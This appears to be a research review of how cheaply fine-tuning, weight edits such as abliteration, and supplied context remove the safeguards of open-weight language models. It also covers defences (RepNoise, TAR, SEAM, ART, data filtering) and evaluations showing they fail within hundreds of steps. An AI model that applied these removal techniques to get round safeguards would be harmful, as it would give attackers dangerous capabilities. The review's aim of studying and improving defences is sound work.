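# Keeping safeguards in openly released AI models from being removed by fine-tuning

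## How easily can fine-tuning remove an open model's safeguards?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. The first and by far the most expensive round of training, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of text and gives the model its knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, to make it follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Both kinds of training proceed in steps, and each step updates the weights.

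Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send it questions. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, have published weights that anyone can download, run and change. Anyone who downloads such a model can continue training it from where the developer stopped.

A model's safeguards are anything built into it to stop it giving harmful help. The most common is refusal training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of this training for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational models Meta released in 2023. First, Meta gathered hostile prompts and trained the models on examples of safe answers. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used the scores to train the chat models further, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, it generated safer answers by putting a reminder to be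 safe and responsible before the prompt, and trained the models to give those answers without the reminder.

A company that keeps its weights private has other defences as well. It can screen prompts and replies, watch for abuse and close accounts. All of that machinery sits outside the weights, on the company's servers, and a person who runs a downloaded copy at home has no need to run the filters too. What remains is whatever the developer trained into the model, and the same person can tamper with that. (Tampering here covers any change to a model's weights or internal workings after release, fine-tuning included.)

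In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on open-weight models. The report's *Background* chapter notes that hostile users can fine-tune the safeguards away and share the altered model, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". The developer also cannot take the weights back. A website can delete its copy, but the French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

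According to a footnote in the risks chapter of NTIA's *Public Safety*, removing the safeguards from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat costs less than $200 and leaves performance intact. The same chapter says one mitigation that might work is to weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release. Researchers have since pursued this through unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), tamper-resistant training such as TAR, and filtering the pretraining data. NTIA would not vouch for any of it, citing "limited technical understanding of the relative efficacy of different safeguards". One of the two papers it cited there, by Li and colleagues, introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons work, on which guessing scores 25%. WMDP measures a model's knowledge rather than its refusals,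 so a model can score well and still refuse every harmful request.

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being, monitoring the evidence, and keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later. The agency based this advice on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and ordinary search engines already make possible. In 2024 it judged that no model, open or closed, gave people trying to make biological or chemical weapons more than they could find on the internet.

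### The Llama 2 experiments

The $200 figure comes from *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), one of several studies that appeared within weeks of each other in October 2023. Meta had hired over 350 people for the first stage of Llama 2-Chat's safety training alone. The 13-billion-weight version refused 99% of the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench test, but only 2% after the researchers fine-tuned it. They also wrote a broader test of 783 prompts and paid three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The fine-tuned model complied with about 99.5% of the prompts in most categories, and with 90% of those asking for hate speech. On eight standard tests of general ability, it did slightly worse than the original on most and slightly better on one.

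Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, obtained much the same result at all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, again for under $200. The largest, which was the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, went from refusing 744 of the 783 prompts to refusing 5. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, showed that the problem was not specific to Meta's training. They removed the safeguards from eight models from five organisations and found the models as helpful as before on ordinary questions.

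Refusal counts can overstate an attack's success, because a model may stop refusing and still give a poor answer. On AdvBench, both Llama 2 teams detected refusals largely by searching for stock phrases. Gade and colleagues therefore also had one person grade the altered model's answers for usefulness. The grader rated them between moderately and very helpful, though this is a single opinion of a 2023 model. The experiments showed that the refusals were cheap to remove. How much harm the model could then do depended on Llama 2's abilities, which both teams thought limited compared with those of future models. Both teams withheld the altered weights, the training data and the details of the method.

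Removing the 13-billion-weight model's safety training cost less than 1/2,700 as much as pretraining it, which Gade and colleagues estimated had cost about $553,000 at the rental prices of the time. The cost of removal then fell further. For Llama 3, Meta's next generation, *Badllama 3* (2024) puts it at under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight one, with the work done in minutes. The result also fits in a small file that other people can add to their own copies, so one person can do the work for everyone who wants it.

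### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning can undo safety training for a few dollars, which would not be possible if that training had fundamentally changed the model. Several lines of evidence suggest that safety training changes the model's behaviour only superficially and leaves its underlying knowledge intact.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found much of the change in the opening words of a reply. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and, at each position $k$ in the answer, compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the pretrained model it came from:

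$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the safety-trained model's predictions and the original model's is zero where they are identical and grows as they differ more. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the original would.

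In the opposite test, the same researchers made the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no refusal training, begin every reply with an apology and "I cannot". The share of harmful requests it answered dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, and for Google's Gemma it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained on enough text can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by the usual measures just by making the first words likely. Nothing in the training teaches the model to refuse later in a reply, because people who write example answers do not start on a harmful reply and then break off to refuse. And a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring model has nothing to penalise.

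Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards in a few steps. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2-Chat model to undo its safety training, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four steps and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning changed the opening tokens of the model's answers most.

More recent work looks inside the network. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that safety training mainly controls routing: the model recognises a harmful request somewhere in its middle layers, and the last layers turn that recognition into a refusal. To find where refusals are fragile they used the Fisher information matrix,

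$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct response to example $i$, in other words the direction in which a change of weights alters that probability fastest. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$ indicates how badly a small change in the worst direction can disturb the behaviour. After light fine-tuning on harmless material, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one part of the final layer, and only 1.2-fold for science questions. The internal signal for refusal was still there. A stronger signal for compliance had overtaken it. A few safety examples were enough to bring the refusals back, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from others.

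*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 paper on safety loss in fine-tuning, lists two explanations besides refusals being only a few tokens deep: refusals may depend on a sparse set of weights, or models may be "elastic", tending to return to their pretrained behaviour because pretraining involved so much more data. These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for a fix. If refusals are too shallow, better refusal training might solve the problem. If models are elastic, any behaviour added late and with little training will be at a disadvantage against pretrained behaviour.

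### Safety lost by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data, as Guo and colleagues did, poses a different problem from deliberately removing safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured both in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). When they fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat model to remove its safeguards, the share of harmful requests that received answers rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 80%. When they instead fine-tuned it on ordinary, widely used instruction data, as a business might, the share rose to between 12% and 19%, depending on the dataset. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through the company's service, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on one such harmless dataset.

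Later models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 after training on school mathematics problems, though smaller than those after a deliberate attack. The size of the loss is less certain. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful answers from almost none to as much as 85.7%, far above the 2023 figures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, found that the measured harm changed, often considerably, with the dataset, the model and even the random seed of the training run, which is a reason for caution about any single figure.

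Accidental and deliberate removal of safeguards call for different threat models, or assumptions about what an attacker has and can do. Someone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident wants to keep them and will accept help. In the 2023 experiments, mixing refusal examples into the harmless data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to around 20%, and a closed provider could make such mixing compulsory. Someone who wants to remove an open model's refusals will leave those examples out. A method's success with well-meaning users is therefore little evidence that an open model can withstand an attacker. Tamper resistance, the amount of tampering a safeguard withstands before the harmful behaviour returns, has to be measured against people trying to remove the safeguard.

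### Modified models in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. They judge that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that release is irreversible. Tamper-resistant training and data filtering had begun to appear in real products by then, but they list how well these methods prevent real misuse as a key gap in the evidence. The report also puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

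Most people who want a model without refusals do not have to make one. In 2023, Gade and colleagues found "uncensored" Llama 2 variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). One common label, "abliterated", goes back to a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can control whether it refuses. The number of labelled models shows that they are easy to get, but not how thoroughly their safeguards were removed or how many people use them. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or for writing malicious code. In October it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed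 up.

The biggest change since 2023 is in what models can do once their refusals are removed. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's September 2026 tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. NTIA was willing to wait in 2024 partly because that year's models could add little, but that premise has weakened, at least for cyberattacks.

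Even so, the case for open weights is strong. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues point out that published weights let people who can't afford that adapt one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patients' records on site. Outsiders can look for flaws that the developer missed, and much of the research described above depended on that access. Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who worries about their free distribution, accepts that they help defenders investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risk.

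Nearly all of these uses involve changing the model, often by fine-tuning, the same operation that removes refusals. A developer could in principle prevent this kind of tampering by publishing weights that no further training can usefully alter, but the hospital and the translators would then have little use for the model.

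## Can training make a safeguard survive fine-tuning?

Hospitals and translators need to fine-tune the models they download, so researchers have looked for training that blocks only harmful fine-tuning. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed making a chosen harmful task so hard to teach a model that an attacker would do just as well starting from an untrained one, while keeping the model useful for other work.

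One method simulates the attack during training. In each round, the algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, measures how well the copy has learned it, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. This is a form of meta-learning, which is training that shapes how a model will respond to later training. The algorithm also measures performance on a task the developer wants to keep, so that the model doesn't lose all its abilities.

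The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise a person's profession but not their gender, and the researchers had replaced every pronoun with "they" to make gender hard to guess. An attacker who tried 50 fine-tuning set-ups on the blocked model predicted gender no better than with an untrained model. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps during training was enough to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps, whereas a simpler method without rehearsal had no effect. The developer had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

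### Pushing dangerous knowledge towards noise

For models with billions of weights, researchers first tried unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with their test. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. RMU trains the model on two collections of text, a dangerous one to forget and another to retain. On the first, it pushes the activations in a few layers towards random noise, so the later layers get little useful information. On the second, it keeps the activations as they were. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for adding this noise indiscriminately, since dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model.

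RMU was not designed to withstand fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, used a similar idea against attackers who have the weights. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The first term is the model's prediction error on harmless text, which training keeps low. The second, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The third is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

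RepNoise includes a noise term because raising the error on harmful answers mainly changes the last layers, and an attacker can quickly reverse that. RepNoise changes the whole network. When the researchers kept the earliest layers fixed during training, the protection disappeared.

The RepNoise team tested it on the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, using a classifier that scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The strongest attacks raised the unprotected model's score from 0.05 to above 0.7, and extra refusal training made no difference. With RepNoise, the score stayed at or below 0.13. The protected model lost about one point on MMLU and learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. But the team reported that more intensive fine-tuning could still defeat RepNoise, and so could fine-tuning on harmful questions from a collection not used in RepNoise training. The second weakness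 is serious because a developer cannot know which examples an attacker will use.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, combined the two approaches in a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). It starts with unlearning and then rehearses attacks, as Henderson and colleagues had done, on a model with 8 billion weights. For dangerous knowledge it works as follows:

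1. The developer installs an initial safeguard. This is an unlearning method much like RMU, which pushes the activations for each token of dangerous text towards a random vector of its own.
2. The algorithm attacks a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. At intervals along the attack, it measures how far the copy is from the state the defender wants. This measurement is the tamper-resistance loss.
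4. It updates the original weights to lower that loss, and at the same time to lower a second loss that protects ordinary ability. Then it returns to the second step, 750 times in all.

TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift of the weights. It calculates a correction after the attack and applies it directly to the weights from before the attack. An exact update would have to trace the effect of every weight through the whole attack, which takes too much computation for a model this size.

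The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of attacks simulated during training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, measured on dangerous texts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss that protects ordinary ability, measured on harmless texts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$. It is the sum of the model's prediction error on those texts and the distance between its activations and those of the model after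 the first step. The two constants $\lambda$ weight the two losses. For biosecurity, the team gave tamper resistance four times the weight of ordinary ability.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An attacker tries to lower the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in a dangerous text. Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker would only have had to keep training. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge.

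They therefore maximised entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v,$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is highest when the model considers all tokens equally likely, in other words when it has no idea what comes next. It has a ceiling, and training could eventually bring the model close to it at every step of the simulated attack. The effect also outlasted the rehearsal. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell to a useful level, while an older unlearning method gave way in under 20 steps. Resistance lasted longer as the team lengthened the rehearsed attacks from 8 steps to 64, which suggests that a developer can buy more of it with more computing power.

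The main test used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. For biosecurity, it included 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The biosecurity questions come from WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and the general-knowledge questions come from MMLU, excluding the related subjects.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
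|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Before any attack, RMU and TAR lowered the original score by similar amounts, 39.3 and 42.4 points. Attackers then regained 33.7 points against RMU, or 86% of the reduction, but only 7.1 against TAR, or about 17%. The rehearsal accounts for the difference, since the score climbed back to 61.6% with TAR's initial safeguard alone. Results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, with average scores after attack of 27.1% and 28.6%.

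The safeguard lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. A milder version, with equal weight on the two losses, lowered it by only 4.8 points but let attackers reach 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the protected model's economics score by 5 points and its biosecurity score by only 2. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users whose own data include the forbidden material may end up with a poor model. A hospital that works on infectious disease could easily have such data.

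TAR did much less for refusals, possibly because refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in place. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. TAR also lowered the score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### How the safeguards fared in other hands

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim and RepNoise's on the models the two teams had released.

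Qi and colleagues began by repeating the original attacks with the original code. The RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without protection. They repeated three attacks on TAR in the same way. The TAR team had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the new runs, each of the three brought the score above 60% at least once. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so nobody had misreported anything. But an attacker who fails can run the attack again, so a safeguard that holds four times out of five adds little to the effort required.

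The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's training code with a widely used public library, and small changes to the set-up made them succeed consistently against TAR. The original paper's results already included one variation that largely broke TAR, though the paper did not emphasize it. The first TAR model's score also understated how much biosecurity knowledge remained in the model. When the researchers put the questions in its usual chat format, it answered more than 45% correctly without any fine-tuning.

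They also found damage that did not show up in the general-knowledge score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the revised TAR model scored 4.8%, down from 74.4%. It often produced nonsense, including in reply to harmless biology questions such as what microbiology is. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original Llama 3 did (18.8% against 4.3% on one test), perhaps because TAR's training had undone some of the earlier refusal training.

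Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised paper. They traced the chat-format problem to dangerous material mistakenly included in the data for knowledge the model was meant to keep, and a retrained model no longer had the problem. They also found that their software had not shuffled the data as they intended, so the test attacks had presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. With both faults corrected, TAR held consistently for 500 steps and became unpredictable by 1,000, which reduced the claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

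There is still a case for these defences. TAR was trained against attacks of only 64 steps, so holding for 500 is real generalisation. Training it against one more attack, which had broken an earlier version, cut the score after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. Neither team had promised complete protection. Rosati and colleagues had listed ways RepNoise fails, and TAR's developers wrote that attackers can eventually get around any such safeguard. Qi and colleagues accept that these methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and that even a weaker safeguard could help people who would otherwise remove one by accident. They object to claims about determined attackers, who need only one attack that works.

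*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) compares the methods. Domenic Rosati, the first author, had also led the work on RepNoise. The team fine-tuned protected versions of Llama 3.1 at five training speeds until the models passed 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions or reached 510 steps. The step counts are averages of three runs.

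| Safeguard | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60%, slowest speed | Steps to pass 60%, four faster speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 10–30 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached | 30–40 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 66–126 |

With TAR, attackers needed roughly three to seven times as many steps as they did without a safeguard, although part of that increase comes from TAR's lower starting score. RMU and RepNoise barely slowed them. All three safeguards held to the end of the test at the slowest training speed, but an attacker has no reason to train that slowly. When attackers did break TAR, they needed at most 126 steps, well short of the 500 in its revised paper, though the two teams used slightly different versions of Llama and judged success differently.

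Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and reached a similar conclusion. Developers often report that their safeguards resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people test them, the best safeguards last "only around several hundred steps", and the more resistant ones tend to take away much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. This is partly the defenders' own assessment, since the co-authors include people who worked on self-destructing models, RepNoise and TAR. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They suggest rehearsing a wider range of attacks or starting the defensive training earlier, during pretraining, but say that training after pretraining may be unable to remove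 some kinds of knowledge.

### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) takes the older phrase more literally. Its method, SEAM, allows harmful fine-tuning to proceed but makes it ruin the model. Every training step follows the gradient of the model's error. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, $y^-$, with the gradient for harmless ones, $y^{\text{ret}}$:

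$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; y^-),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; y^{\text{ret}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to minimise this cosine, so that a training step that improves harmful answers also worsens ordinary ones. Another loss term makes harmful answers less likely from the start, and training on refusals keeps the model stable. An attacker should then have to choose between a model that refuses and one that no longer works. The paper leaves open what happens when an attacker deliberately tries to preserve the model's other abilities.

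In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed that well-known methods that need few resources can get past both SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3.1 also cast doubt on SEAM, succeeding on 77% of harmful prompts with no added safeguard, 73% with SEAM and 50% with TAR. They trained their own copies of the safeguards, so the original developers could argue that better-tuned versions might protect better.

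Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which extends rehearsal to direct edits of the weights. In each round, the algorithm simulates edits that remove the model's internal refusal signal and selects the one that does the most damage. It then updates the original weights so that even the edited model is bad at producing harmful answers, while a second loss preserves refusals.

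On Llama 3.1, ART cut the success rate of such edits from 99% to 65%, but it did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR brought the success rates to 67% for the edits and 43% for fine-tuning, the best balance of any combination Kuo and colleagues tried. ART alone made a smaller model refuse 11% of harmless requests, when it had refused none before. Even the best combination left the model far more harmful after an attack than before one. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to harmful knowledge that the model gains in pretraining and that these safeguards don't remove.

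## Is a model safer if it never learned the dangerous material?

Unlearning, TAR and refusal training all start with a model already trained on dangerous subjects, and fine-tuning tends to bring that knowledge back. Data filtering removes documents on those subjects before pretraining. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to train it on the subject from scratch. That should take far more training, and the attacker must also find suitable text. Refusals also matter less, because a model that complies with every request can still only provide information it has learned.

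### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch. The team came from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes its models and data), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions. The models differed only in what the team had filtered out of the training data. The team did the pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, which helps explain why few researchers outside companies do such experiments.

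The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as close to biological weapons work. A second pass had cut the list to the 6,178 terms most relevant to that subject. Any document containing at least two of them went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell the dangerous material from ordinary biology and everything else. Looking up words takes little computation, and more than 90% of documents never reached the classifier. Filtering all the text added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

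The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but around half of what it flagged was irrelevant. Even with the classifier, the filter removed an article about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. The "strong" filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

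The team had to fix WMDP before using it to measure what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biosecurity questions, and three other language models could answer almost a third of them from the answer choices alone. The team removed the questions those models could answer this way, and also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

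| Training data | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the harder version, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance, which is still 25%. General ability barely changed, though the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. However, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. A Llama 3.1 model of similar size scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model.

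The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. For comparison, it attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. The team left out TAR because training it takes a lot of compute and is hard to get right.

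The paper plots the scores after attack as curves, without exact figures, but the ranking is clear. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, the circuit-breaking model's scores returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little tampering. The filtered models' scores also rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering increased resistance by more than ten times as much as earlier methods had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtering therefore also protects users who might otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

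Ten thousand training steps still take an attacker little compute, as the team acknowledges. The team expects a shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce and genuinely hazardous material would be harder to assemble. EleutherAI claims only that filtering may be enough against attackers who lack data. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, went further in the University of Oxford's announcement, saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment does not support that statement, because the filtered models did learn some of the dangerous material during the attacks.

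### Supplying the missing text

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance when they saw only the questions, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were also given the abstracts. A web search tool could supply such text automatically.

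Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the model's handling of a subject wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breaking answered poorly even when given the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection of the defences the team tried. But none of them withstood fine-tuning followed by supplied text, because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the text provides the information that filtering kept out of training.

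The team also had a language model rewrite biology papers so that they were wrong, and mixed them into the last stage of training to fill the gap left by filtering. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' biosecurity scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the models guess which answers looked right.

In 2025 the team played down the danger of supplied text, arguing that a person with a search engine could read the same material without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) no longer accepts this argument. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A capable assistant could likewise help an attacker who already has the relevant papers act on them. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries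 that his paper painted "a too rosy picture". In his view, a robust safeguard would have to prevent a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

### Facts, habits and hacking

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Two other groups, led by Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li, removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-weight models. The filtered one resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

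They suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. Technical facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has not read those documents has trouble producing them. Being rude or agreeing to a request takes no rare facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any part of its training data. A model may even need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from small models. If it is right, a developer who wants a model to refuse still has to train it to refuse, despite the weaknesses of that training.

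Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering and does not durably protect against narrower topics. One likely reason is that a model can learn much of what a narrow topic requires from the surrounding literature. They also ask whether models could piece together dangerous abilities from documents that pass the filter, since language models can infer facts from hints scattered across their training data. More capable models would presumably be better at this.

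The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls the curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It also says that researchers do not understand which capabilities this safeguard works for.

Results from companies are difficult to interpret because companies disclose little. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, as a case where filtering proved ineffective. OpenAI found this while testing how dangerous the model could become in the worst case. Anthropic, by contrast, reported results much like those of Deep Ignorance, and O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile OpenAI's results with Anthropic's. The outcome may depend on how a company filters, but developers often don't document how much data they removed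 or how much computation they used to find it.

Cybersecurity may be the hardest field to filter. To fix a flaw in a program, a defender has to recognise it and often has to understand how someone would exploit it. Much of what else an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which is among the main things customers want from a model. A filter would therefore have to leave in much of what an attacker needs to avoid making the model a poor programmer.

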